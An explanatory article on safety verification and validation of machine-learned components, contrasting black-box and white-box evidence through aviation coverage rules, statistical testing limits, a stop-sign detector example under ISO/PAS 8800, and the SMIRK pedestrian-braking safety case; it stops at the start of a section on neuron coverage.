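# Black-box and white-box views of AI components in safety verification and validation

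## What black-box and white-box mean in safety engineering

Safety engineering is the work of showing, before people depend on a machine, that it is unlikely enough to harm them. Many such machines now contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. The pedestrian detector in a car is a typical case. To build one, engineers collect labelled pictures and run an optimisation procedure that adjusts the weights of a neural network (the numbers, often millions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output) until its outputs mostly match the labels.

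Someone must still argue that the car is safe. They can take a black-box view of the detector and judge it only by its inputs and outputs, or take a white-box view and also use knowledge of its internals as evidence. Internals here include the architecture, the training data, the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate values the network computes on the way to an answer.

### Verification, validation and their levels

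Verification checks that a system meets its stated requirements, while validation checks that the requirements and the finished system are adequate for safe use in the real world. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, describes verification as checking whether engineers built the system correctly and validation as checking whether they built the right system. For example, a car maker might require its detector to find 99% of pedestrians within 50 metres in daylight. Verification would measure the detection rate on suitable pictures. Validation would check whether 50 metres leaves enough room to brake and whether owners will drive only by day. The detector can pass verification even if the car fails validation. Machine learning researchers use "validation" much more narrowly, to mean tuning a model on data held out from training,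 so a high "validation accuracy" does not establish that a system is safe.

Both kinds of check happen at several levels. At the lowest level, engineers run the trained model by itself on stored data. At the next, they test the component, which is the model plus the software that prepares its inputs and cleans up its outputs, on the computer that will run it in the product. The third level is the whole system, such as the car or aircraft that contains the component. The last is operation, when the maker monitors the product as customers use it. Testing guidelines from the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2020) follow a similar order, from component tests through integration and system tests to maintenance. A newer ISO/IEC specification (2025) has separate types of test for data quality and for the model.

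A result at one level does not carry over to the next without an argument. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, point out that a rule against hitting pedestrians concerns the car and the pedestrians together, so nobody can check it on one part alone. A detector that misses a person in one video frame out of fifty may do no harm if the tracking software bridges the gap, while a detector with a better average may lose the same person for two full seconds. Tests on stored images also cannot reproduce the closed loop in the car, where the detector's outputs change its next inputs because braking changes what the camera sees.

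### What the tester sees and what the argument uses

The terms black-box and white-box conflate access, meaning whether the tester can see inside a system, with evidence, meaning whether the safety argument uses what is inside. Corso and colleagues call a system a black box if its model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly, a white box if engineers can describe it analytically or in a formal modelling language, and a gray box if it lies in between. Because this definition covers both access and evidence, a detector can be a black box even to the car maker that trained it and has all its weights. If the network is so large that nobody can derive anything useful from the weights, the maker will argue from test results instead. When Corso and colleagues wrote in 2020, analysts could already prove properties of small networks from their weights, but networks with millions or billions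 of weights were generally too large for that.

Conversely, an approval authority that never sees a supplier's model weights may still rely on second-hand white-box evidence, such as the supplier's records of which pictures were used in training. For an assurance case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use), the evidence matters more than the access, because access adds nothing to the case unless someone uses it to produce evidence.

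A system's structure can also be transparent while one of its parts is opaque. The National Academies reproduce a typical software architecture for a self-driving vehicle. Its perception subsystem has eight computer vision components for different sensors and tasks. Their outputs go to modules that fuse the data and estimate the vehicle's location, then to planners that choose a path, and then to a controller. With this diagram, engineers can identify every part and connection, trace a possible collision back to a missed detection, work out how often the planner can tolerate one, and add a second sensor to catch some of the misses. This white-box reasoning about the vehicle yields a limit on errors, such as one missed pedestrian in a given number of encounters, but the diagram can't show that a particular vision network stays within that limit. Inspecting the network doesn't help either,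 because its contents are numbers with no labels to explain what they represent.

### Requirements, tests and code in conventional software

Developers of conventional safety software use both views, in a fixed order. In civil aviation, the main guidance for getting airborne software approved is DO-178C. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, explain the scheme in its predecessor, DO-178B, which is the same in the respects that matter here. They avoid the terms "black-box testing" and "white-box testing" because, in their view, both terms, especially the second, obscure the link between a test and a requirement.

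A system safety assessment assigns the software a level, with level A for the most critical functions. Developers write high-level requirements, refine them into low-level requirements, and write code to meet those. Testers derive test cases from the requirements, and the project must be able to trace each requirement to its tests and each piece of code to the tests that exercised it. These tests are close to black-box, since the tester starts from what the software should do. After the tests have run, analysts inspect the code to measure structural coverage, meaning how much of the program's internals the tests exercised.

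Higher levels require more test coverage. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At level A, they must achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

An invented rule for thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing and are dangerous in flight, shows how this works. The reversers deploy if the pilot commands it (A) and either the wheels carry weight (B) or the wheels are spinning (C). In logical form the decision is A and (B or C). Three conditions allow eight combinations of true and false, and four of them are enough for MC/DC:

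| Test | A: pilot commands | B: weight on wheels | C: wheels spinning | Reversers deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | true |
| 2 | false | true | false | false |
| 3 | true | false | false | false |
| 4 | true | false | true | true |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A and have different outcomes, so A affects the outcome independently. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. Tests 1 and 2 alone would satisfy the weaker rule for level B, but a program that ignored B and C would also pass them, and it would let the pilot deploy the reversers in mid-air.

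In this strict form, a decision with n conditions generally needs at least n + 1 tests, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. With ten conditions, that is at least 11 tests instead of 1,024. NASA's software handbook recommends MC/DC where testing every combination is impractical. *Modified Condition/Decision Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection* (Kvalsvik, 2025) describes a looser variant in which other conditions may also change, provided they cannot influence the outcome. This variant reduces the ten-condition case to seven tests. Kvalsvik notes that the automotive safety standard ISO 26262 also calls for MC/DC.

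The measure is useful when it shows that coverage is incomplete. Suppose the reverser code contains a fourth condition, a switch that a programmer added for bench testing and forgot. No requirement mentions the switch, so no requirement-based test flips it, and the analysis finds a condition that never affected the outcome. Engineers must then add the missing test or requirement, or remove the code. Hayhurst and colleagues describe this as a main purpose of structural coverage, because tests derived from requirements cannot by themselves show that a program has no unintended functions. The analysis works because every line of code should trace to a requirement.

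### Where the scheme fails for a trained network

For a pedestrian detector, engineers can still partly specify the top of this chain by setting a detection rate and a distance. But they cannot define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so testers depend on human labels to decide whether an answer is right. ISO/IEC's guidelines describe the difficulty of determining expected results, called the test oracle problem, as the main challenge in testing AI-based systems.

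The chain from requirements to implementation breaks at the level of individual weights, because no low-level requirement stands behind any single weight. The optimiser set all the weights together to lower the total error on the training pictures. An analyst therefore cannot trace one weight to a requirement, or remove it as an unintended function. Structural coverage also loses its purpose, because the program that runs a network is largely a set of loops that multiply and add. A handful of pictures will execute nearly all of it, whether or not the network can tell a person from a lamp post. Researchers have proposed an alternative called neuron coverage, which counts activated neurons instead of executed lines. Ordinary code inspection is still useful, but only as evidence about the loops, which may contain bugs.

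In a learned component, data take over part of the role of the requirements. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers and researchers from the aviation, rail and car industries, contrasts classical algorithms, whose behaviour comes essentially from instructions, with learned components, whose behaviour comes essentially from data. The National Academies go further and call the set of training examples the component's specification. This specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect every possible input, and a wrong label in it acts like a wrong requirement. Omissions are also harder to notice, since a reviewer can see that a written requirement leaves out wheelchairs by reading it, but has to search deliberately to find the same gap in a million pictures. The learning-assurance process being developed in aviation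 therefore extends traceability to the data.

Even with good data, a trained model would still have some error. Delseny and colleagues trace this error to three sources in the training process. The chosen family of functions may not contain the true relation between input and output. The training set is only a sample, so the function that fits it best may not be the one that fits the world best. The optimiser may also fail to find the best available fit. Conventional programs have no direct counterpart to these errors, so safety arguments about learned components need some properties of their own.

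### Properties particular to learned components

Generalisation is how well performance on the data used in development carries over to new data from the same conditions. Engineers usually measure it on examples kept out of training, which works only if those examples do not share the training set's accidental patterns. The National Academies mention a classifier for bears and dogs that identified bears by the snow in the background. It would have done well on held-out pictures from the same collection. One remedy in their report is for the team that verifies the component to specify and collect its own data.

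Much therefore depends on how well the data represent the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work. Even when the data cover every condition, training can reduce a network's accuracy on rare cases to improve it on common ones, because it normally minimises the average error. In road traffic, the rare cases may be the fatal ones. The National Academies recommend a catalogue of scenarios with a separate accuracy target for each.

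Distribution shift is a difference between the data used in development and the data a system receives in use. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021) gives changed weather and different camera set-ups in cars as causes. The National Academies give the example of medical imaging systems that are trained on patients at a university hospital and then installed in a hospital with a different mix of patients. Good generalisation does not protect against distribution shift, because generalisation is by definition performance on new data from the same conditions as the development data.

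Robustness is the degree to which outputs stay correct when inputs are disturbed, for example by rain on a lens or by an attacker who alters a few pixels. The National Academies reported in 2025 that the best accuracy under attack on RobustBench, a public benchmark for such attacks, was not much above 70%. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a stated set, can certify robustness against some narrowly defined disturbances. In the Academies' judgement, these methods do not scale to large networks, so verification has to rely on testing.

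The last property, calibration, concerns a component's estimates of its uncertainty. If a calibrated network assigns a probability of 0.99 to a set of places where a pedestrian might walk next, the pedestrian will walk to one of them 99% of the time. A planner can use these probabilities to slow down when uncertainty is high. Houben and colleagues report that neural networks tend to be overconfident, especially on unfamiliar data, where a planner most needs accurate estimates.

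Testers can measure calibration and robustness from outside, but to judge representativeness they need the data or good records of them. These count as white-box evidence even if nobody inspects the weights. Any judgment of representativeness also assumes that the data vary in all the ways that new situations will, which the National Academies find nobody can check before deployment.

### The three tasks of black-box safety validation

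Corso and colleagues describe a common set-up for testing whole systems from outside. The tester runs the system in a simulator and disturbs its surroundings: another aircraft turns, a pedestrian steps out. Let x stand for a whole sequence of disturbances, f(x) for the course of events that results, p(x) for the likelihood of x in real use, and ψ for the safety property. For two aircraft, ψ might be that they never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. Writing f(x) ∉ ψ for a course of events that violates the property, the tester can attempt three tasks:

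- Falsification: find any x for which f(x) ∉ ψ.
- Most-likely failure analysis: among all x for which f(x) ∉ ψ, find the one with the largest p(x).
- Failure probability estimation: compute P(fail) = E[1{f(x) ∉ ψ}], the average, over disturbances drawn according to p, of a quantity that is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

Falsification does not require knowing p. A search algorithm tries disturbances and moves toward those that bring the system closer to failure, for instance by reducing the distance at which two aircraft pass. One counterexample is enough to show that the simulated system violates the property, but failing to find one proves little. The search may also return an implausible counterexample, such as one in which a pedestrian runs faster than any human can. Searching for the most likely failure is one way to filter these out.

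Only failure probability estimation gives the kind of figure that may be needed for qualification (accepting a component as fit for a stated safety-related use), and that figure can be no more accurate than p. When failures are rare, testers can use importance sampling, which means drawing dangerous scenarios more often than they occur in real life and correcting for this in the calculation. This takes far fewer runs but makes the result depend more on the simulator and on p.

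### What a run without failures can support

There is a basic limit on what plain testing can establish, whatever is inside the box. Suppose a component goes through n trials without a failure, and let p now be its probability of failure in one trial. The chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester looks for the value of p at which so clean a run would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

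For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. If the failure probability were higher than this, n trials would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. A tester who sees no failures in n trials can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is at most about 3/n. Supporting a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Supporting 10⁻⁹ takes about 3 billion, or about 340,000 years if each trial is an hour of flight. A single failure in the n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

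Even these numbers hold only if the trials are independent, the inputs follow the same distribution as in real use, and the system does not change during testing. Thirty thousand consecutive frames from one drive are far from equivalent to thirty thousand separate encounters. For a learned component, matching the inputs to real use is again the problem of representativeness. Repairing a fault partway through testing creates a new system, and retraining a network can alter every weight in it, so strictly the count restarts from zero after either change.

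The 10⁻⁹ limit comes from civil aviation, where it is the customary maximum rate of catastrophic failures per hour of flight. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) defend it as reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would have about a one in ten chance of suffering even one such failure in 30 years. Whether anyone can show that software meets the limit is a separate question.

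In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded that nobody could measure the reliability of such software. They first considered testing it as a black box. If a system has a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, waiting for a single failure would take over a million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel. Extrapolating from the rate at which debugging removes faults would also take too long. For one experimental program, finding just the last bug that the extrapolation required would have taken about 340,000 years. They allowed exceptions for systems that receive inputs very seldom and that testers can run much faster than real time, but flight control systems do not qualify.

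Butler and Finelli then considered the system's internal structure, and this half of their paper bears more directly on white-box evidence. Suppose three teams write three versions of a program, and the system acts on a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million executions, and the versions fail independently, a coincident failure has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹² per execution. Independence would therefore offer a way around the testing limit. Without it, the chance of system failure in an hour of one execution per second could be as high as about one in a hundred. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would predict. Knowledge of the structure supports a strong claim only with an assumption, in this case independence, and testing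 that assumption takes as long as testing the system. Independence would be similarly doubtful for two detectors trained on overlapping sets of pictures.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different method. In their Bayesian analysis, a tester who starts with no opinion and sees t hours without a failure should give even odds that the next t hours will also be free of failures. Showing a median time to failure of a billion hours therefore takes a billion hours of failure-free operation, unless the tester starts with strong and well-founded beliefs. They examined possible sources of such beliefs and found each one limited. A good record with a development method supports only modest claims, because the record is short and the next product is never quite the same. A mathematical proof covers a formal description of the product and its environment, which may not match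 the real ones. Combining the sources helps, but in their view not by the several orders of magnitude required.

Aviation regulators had responded by setting no numerical failure rate for software and asking instead for good practice, including the traceability and coverage described above. Littlewood and Strigini thought this fell far short of the assurance needed. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they held that the basic message still stood. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the doubt was now whether the simulation and the judgement of its outputs could be trusted. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, since the limit depends on the system and on what evidence its makers can gather.

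The more practical remedy in their 1993 paper is to design the rest of the system so that the software does not have to achieve 10⁻⁹. British nuclear guidance of the time let designers assume a failure probability no better than 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software, and separate protective mechanisms had to provide any further risk reduction. Supporting a claim of 10⁻⁴ takes about 30,000 realistic demands without a failure, which is feasible to test. A runtime monitor, which checks a component during operation and triggers a safe fallback, applies the same idea to a learned component.

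## Stop-sign and pedestrian detectors in cars

A car maker can first set a limit on how often the whole car may fail, then ask how good a network must be. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works down from that limit to a camera system that recognises traffic signs. BSI, the British standards body, published the example to illustrate ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. The example follows a single pass through a process that a real project would repeat many times.

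### From missed signs to video frames

In the example, a camera sends video to software that cleans up each image and rejects unusable ones. A neural network then draws a box around each sign and labels it. The results go into a database that tracks objects over time, and a decision component uses the database to choose when to brake.

Safety engineers start with a requirement for the vehicle, which limits how many stop signs it may miss per 1,000 miles. Hawkins gives no number, so suppose the limit is one and the car passes 200 stop signs in that distance. The probability of missing any single sign must then be no more than 1 in 200, or 0.5%.

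This limit applies to signs, but the network works on frames, and each sign appears in many of them. The system architect therefore has to specify how many frames with a detection the decision component needs before it acts. Engineers also work out how far away the car must recognise a sign, given its top speed and its braking on a bad road. From an analysis of this kind, Hawkins derives three safety requirements for the network:

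- It must detect a stop sign on the car's path, in the correct location, in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it must report none in more than 99% of frames. (The original wording is ambiguous, but this is the most natural reading.)
- It must place each stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

At 30 frames a second, a network with a false-detection rate of 1% would report a phantom stop sign about every three seconds. The car can use such a network safely only if the decision component ignores isolated detections.

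Hawkins translates all three requirements into a single score, mean average precision (mAP), and sets a minimum of 0.90, because developers don't train a network against requirements in miles and metres. Precision is the share of reported signs that are real, and recall is the share of real signs that the network reports. If developers let the network report signs at lower confidence, recall rises and precision usually falls. Average precision summarises this trade-off for one type of sign, and mAP is the mean over all types. A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true box enough. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

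The translation loses information, because a network that never raised a false alarm but found only 91% of signs would have an average precision of about 0.91, so it would pass the mAP test but fail the 95% requirement. Hawkins accepts that engineers must justify the threshold against all three safety requirements, partly by calculating real distances from the video and comparing them with the overlap scores. The network must also keep its score of 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign.

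### Why a frame score does not fix a failure rate

At 50 km/h, a car covers 80 metres in 5.8 seconds. Assuming its camera takes 30 frames a second, it would record about 173 frames in that time, and a network that only just met the 95% requirement would miss the sign in about nine of them.

Nine scattered misses would probably do no harm, but nine in a row might. Let q be the probability that the network misses the sign in one frame, given that it missed it in the frame before. If only the previous frame matters, the probability of ten misses in a row, starting at a given frame, is 0.05 × q⁹. The network misses 5% of frames in every row of this table:

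| Chance that another miss follows a miss (q) | Chance of ten misses in a row |
|---|---|
| 5% (errors are independent) | 0.05¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹³ |
| 50% | about 10⁻⁴ |
| 90% | about 2% |
| 100% (errors are fully correlated) | 5% |

If the errors are fully correlated, the network finds 95% of signs in every frame and never finds the other 5%. It still meets the frame requirement, but a car that passed 200 signs in 1,000 miles would miss ten of them, which is ten times the limit assumed above.

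Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because most causes of a miss last longer than a thirtieth of a second. A branch across the sign or low sun behind it may be there for the whole approach. The 95% average also gives every frame the same weight, regardless of the car's distance from the sign. A car braking gently, at 3 metres per second squared, needs about 32 metres to stop from 50 km/h, so a first detection closer than that comes too late for a gentle stop.

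To convert a per-frame score into a failure rate for the car, engineers would also need to know how errors cluster across frames and how many detections the decision component requires. They can avoid guessing at that correlation by testing whole approaches to different signs and counting each approach as one trial. By the 3/n rule, supporting an upper limit of one miss in 200 approaches would take about 600 representative approaches without a miss.

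### Data, verification and known weaknesses

Most of the white-box evidence in the stop-sign example comes from the data, which Hawkins requires to be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. The images must be representative of what the car's own camera records, and the signs must be types found on British roads. Each labelled box must contain the whole sign, even where something hides part of it. Every type of sign must have the same number of examples, and the data must include every viable combination of weather, light, obscuration and damage.

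The example uses about 52,000 images from German roads, with 43 types of sign. The images come from a different camera, which Hawkins accepts because its resolution is identical and its performance comparable. The team removes signs that do not apply in Britain, merges the rare wildlife warnings into one class and discards surplus speed-limit signs. The data contain too little heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic weather, using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for rain and glare. It then checks a random sample of the results.

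Some of these steps do not fully meet the requirements behind them. Removing German signs does not add any British signs that German roads lack. Completeness is also very hard to achieve. The six conditions have three or four settings each, which makes 1,728 combinations. Covering each combination once for all 43 types of sign would take more than 74,000 images, more than the whole data set contains, although some of the combinations could never occur.

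The developers start from the weights of a network that an autonomous truck had used. They train many candidates, choose the one with the best balance between missed signs and false detections, and record their reasons in a log. People who took no part in development then assemble the verification data, including deliberately hard cases such as an obscured sign in fog and low light.

The target is for the network to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The verifiers add increasing amounts of artificial haze to the images using DeepCert, a method that provides both test results and formal verification. The chosen model keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5. To compare this with a human driver, one would still need to know what visibility on a real road corresponds to that setting.

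Beyond that level of haze, the engineers of the encompassing system take over the problem. Under ISO/PAS 8800, the developers must tell them about any safety requirement that the network does not fully meet, or meets for only part of its possible inputs. The vehicle's engineers can then add a safeguard or renegotiate the requirement. In Hawkins's example, they renegotiate it so that the system only has to operate up to a certain level of fog. Bad test results are therefore useful, because engineers can design around a weakness if they know which conditions trigger it.

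The assurance case brings the evidence together in five steps: the scope, the network's requirements, the data, the training and the verification. It covers only the component and includes no test of the car.

### A completed case: the SMIRK emergency brake

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, extended a similar argument to tests of a whole braking system, though only in a simulator. SMIRK is an open-source system that brakes automatically for pedestrians. A group of Swedish researchers and companies built it so that anyone could inspect a complete safety case for a learned component, and they warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

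They followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), guidance from the University of York whose lead author is also Hawkins. Its six stages cover scoping, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, and call for 34 documents and other items of evidence. The group kept the operational design domain as small as it could, limiting it to a rural road in clear daylight with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

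SMIRK's radar detects objects on a collision course. When one is less than four seconds away, a network with about 7.5 million weights checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A runtime monitor then tests whether the image resembles the training data, and a few simple rules exclude impossible cases, such as a pedestrian flying through the air. If the object passes all these checks, SMIRK brakes at full force.

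The group's hazard analysis identified two dangers. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for no reason, which the group calls ghost braking and which the driver has no chance to counteract. The requirements for pedestrian recognition allow many more misses than false alarms. Engineers from a company that had no part in developing the network tested it on about 209,000 verification images:

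| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a correct detection, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Images with a missed pedestrian, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The first row understates the network's performance, because the total includes images without a pedestrian. By itself, the network found 99.9% of the pedestrians within 80 metres. SMIRK also easily met its requirements for speed and for locating pedestrians to within 50 centimetres.

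Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but their paper gives two different limits for the five-frame sequences. Under the listed requirements, at most 1% of sequences may contain more than one miss, but the results use a limit of 3%. With the monitor, the measured rate was 2.3%, which meets only the 3% limit.

The misses in these sequences were also correlated. With the monitor, SMIRK missed the pedestrian in about 1.9% of frames. If the misses had been independent, about 0.35% of the sequences would have contained two or more, but the actual share was more than six times as high.

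### What the monitor gained and cost

SMIRK's monitor is itself a neural network, an autoencoder, which learns to compress a picture and then rebuild it. Because its training pictures show pedestrians, it rebuilds pedestrians well and other things badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests that the input is out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data. The developers first gave it whole images. It detected large changes such as nightfall, but the background outweighed the differences between a person and a cone. They then gave it only the area around the detected object. This worked better except at close range, so they turned the monitor off for anything nearer than 10 metres.

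Without the monitor, SMIRK exceeds its limit on false positives. About half of the network's false positives were pyramids that it mistook for people. Most of the others were children it had detected, but with bounding boxes that overlapped the true ones too little to count. Braking for a child would have been correct, so the component's score is stricter here than system safety requires. The monitor rejected every pyramid, but it also rejected real pedestrians, which raised the number of misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927.

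The overall miss rate conceals how unevenly these rejections fell. The simulator offered eight human figures, and the developers used three for development, two for internal tests and three for verification. The verification results for males, females and children therefore each describe a single figure, who appears in about 69,300 images:

| Figure | Misses, network alone | Misses, with monitor |
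|---|---|---|
| Male construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |

Borg and colleagues call children the most troublesome slice of the data. However, when SMIRK missed the child, the child was nearly always more than 80 metres away, where SMIRK does not have to work. Within 50 metres, SMIRK missed the child in only 0.81% of images.

The construction worker looks like the more serious problem. The monitor caused 2,762 extra misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were of the worker. Each figure appears in about 30,700 images at that range, so SMIRK missed the worker in at least 8% of them. Borg and colleagues do not report this rate, but it follows from their counts. It exceeds the 7% limit, which SMIRK meets only on average over the three figures. A likely explanation is that the monitor was trained on three people in casual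 and business clothes, and work clothes differed too much from its training data.

SMIRK is designed to ignore an object in all later frames once its monitor has rejected it, which makes such rejections more serious. A single false rejection before braking starts is enough to make the system ignore a pedestrian permanently, whereas the car in the stop-sign example can miss a sign in one frame and detect it in the next. Two systems with the same error rate per frame can therefore fail at very different rates.

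SMIRK was also weak on people at the edge of the camera's view. The network detected 84% of them alone and 78% with the monitor.

### The whole system in the simulator

For the system tests, the developers divided speed, distance, walking angle, appearance and other conditions into ranges, which gave 2,430 possible combinations for pedestrians. They chose 25 scenarios that together cover every pair of values, and added 13 in which a cone, cube or other shape was in the car's path. They then repeated all 38 with random changes of up to 10%.

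In each of the 25 pedestrian scenarios, SMIRK started to brake at the first frame in which the pedestrian was less than four seconds away. The car still hit the pedestrian in two of them, even though the network made no mistake in either. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the brakes barely reduced its speed. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before impact. The developers chose the scenarios to cover many combinations, regardless of how often each would occur on a road, so two in 25 can't be used as the system's failure rate.

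SMIRK did not brake for a simple shape in any of the 26 runs. By the 3/n rule, this result could support only a claim that ghost braking happens in less than about 11% of such encounters, even if simple shapes were representative of the objects on real roads.

The runs also failed to reveal the problem with the construction worker, who appears in only four scenarios, or eight runs including the random variations. If SMIRK had an 8% chance of rejecting the worker at first sight, it would pass all eight runs about half the time. The image tests could reveal the weakness because they included tens of thousands of pictures of the worker, but they could not show how it would affect the car.

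Borg and colleagues acknowledge several limitations of their simulation. The simulated world contains only what a script puts there, so the network was exposed to little of the ordinary clutter that a detector must learn to ignore. The scenery barely changes apart from moving clouds. All the pedestrians have the same radar signature, and all the shapes share another, simpler one. The car stood still while the developers collected the training images. In earlier work, members of the group ran very similar scenarios in two simulators and got considerably different results.

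A case built only in a simulator can still test whether the argument is complete and expose errors in it, as the counts for the construction worker do. Finding out how often the monitor would reject real people, or how dirt on a lens and real radar reflections would change the results, requires real sensors and, eventually, evidence from driving on public roads.

### How the car standards divide the work

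When SMIRK's monitor rejects the construction worker, the system is working as its developers intended, but the result is still dangerous. Car standards treat this kind of failure separately from a malfunction.

ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a memory error that corrupts a network's weights or a bug in the code that runs it. ISO 21448, the standard for "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise without any fault because the function is not good enough for its conditions, as when a detector can't find stop signs in fog. According to Borg and colleagues, engineers following ISO 21448 first verify that the system copes with known hazardous scenarios, then look for unknown ones and estimate how likely the car is to meet any that remain. The standard covers foreseeable misuse by drivers but not deliberate attacks.

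ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts both standards to AI. According to its introduction, it extends ISO 26262 to address malfunctions of an AI system and ISO 21448 to address the system's insufficiencies. It also applies to some AI that ISO 21448 does not cover. An engine controller that uses AI to improve performance, for example, falls outside ISO 21448 because it does not need to understand the traffic around it.

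The ISO document does not cover hazard analysis, so the vehicle's engineers still decide how many missed stop signs are tolerable, using the older standards. It also sets no detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk because, in ISO's view, uses of AI vary too widely and the technology changes too quickly. Each project has to construct its own assurance argument, so the quality of that argument matters more than it would under a standard with fixed pass marks.

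A black-box test can reveal that a detector missed a pedestrian, but not whether the cause was a corrupted weight or a gap in the training data. Error-correcting memory would help with a corrupted weight, and more varied data would help with a gap. Engineers need white-box evidence to choose between these remedies.

The specification may soon change. In February 2026, ISO/IEC/ITU's *New work items* (2026) listed proposals for a Part 1 on definitions and concepts and a Part 2 on general requirements.

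### Grading AI technology by how far existing methods apply

A more general document, ISO/IEC TR 5469, deals with AI in safety functions in any industry. It is a technical report from January 2024, and India has adopted its text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I: developers can build and review the technology under existing functional safety standards.
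- Class II: existing standards do not fully cover it, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that reduce the risk enough.
- Class III: existing standards do not cover it, and no known additional methods would reduce the risk enough.

One product can contain technology from more than one class. The C++ library that performs a network's calculations can be in Class I, while the deep learning model it runs is more likely to be in Class II or III.

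The report combines the class with a usage level. Level A is for AI inside a safety-related system, with A1 for AI that can make automated decisions and A2 for AI that cannot, such as a diagnostic tool. Level B is for AI that engineers use only during development, and it is divided in the same way. AI at level C is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly, while AI at level D is strictly separated from the safety function and cannot affect it. SMIRK's pedestrian detector would be at A1, because its output can trigger the brakes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for all three classes at level D, but the report offers no suitable set of methods for Class III at any other level.

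Under the scheme, architecture matters in these cases because designers who cannot produce enough evidence about a model can instead change the system so that its safety no longer depends on the model. The Bureau of Indian Standards text describes this as a conversion to level C. It is harder to decide whether a particular network belongs in Class II or Class III, because that depends on whether the additional methods are good enough, which a safety case like SMIRK's tries to establish.

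The report describes two ways to gain confidence in a learned model. The first is the white-box route, in which analysts try to extract knowledge from the model that a human can understand. This is generally harder, but if it succeeded completely, it could move the model into Class I. The second is to examine how the developers specified, trained and tested the model. Both the stop-sign example and SMIRK use the second approach.

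Examining the development of a learned model is also difficult because, as the Bureau of Indian Standards text points out, training data added to reduce one risk can affect the measures against others. In conventional software, developers usually design the safeguards against different risks so that they do not interfere, and then test each one separately. But if SMIRK's developers added construction workers to the training data, they would have to repeat the tests for every other kind of pedestrian and check whether the monitor still rejected pyramids.

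TR 5469 is only informative, and the committee is preparing a technical specification, TS 22440, to succeed it. Part 1, which DIN lists among its projects as *Artificial intelligence*, will contain requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. Part 2 will give guidance, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, will contain examples of application. Voting on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026.

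## Neuron coverage as a substitute for code coverage

The safety arguments for the stop-sign network and for SMIRK rest mainly on data and test results. Developers of aircraft software must also show how much of the program their tests exercised. In 2017, Pei, Cao and colleagues proposed a similar measure for neural networks. Their tool, DeepXplore, treats each neuron (a unit that combines several numbers into one) like a program statement and measures the share of neurons that a set of tests activates.

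The idea led to a lot of research. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers published up to April 2025. By then, a series of experiments had largely discredited neuron coverage in its original role as a sign that a test set is thorough enough.

### How the measures work

A test set covers a neuron if at least one test drives the neuron's output above a chosen threshold:

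neuron coverage = (number of neurons covered) / (number of neurons in the network)

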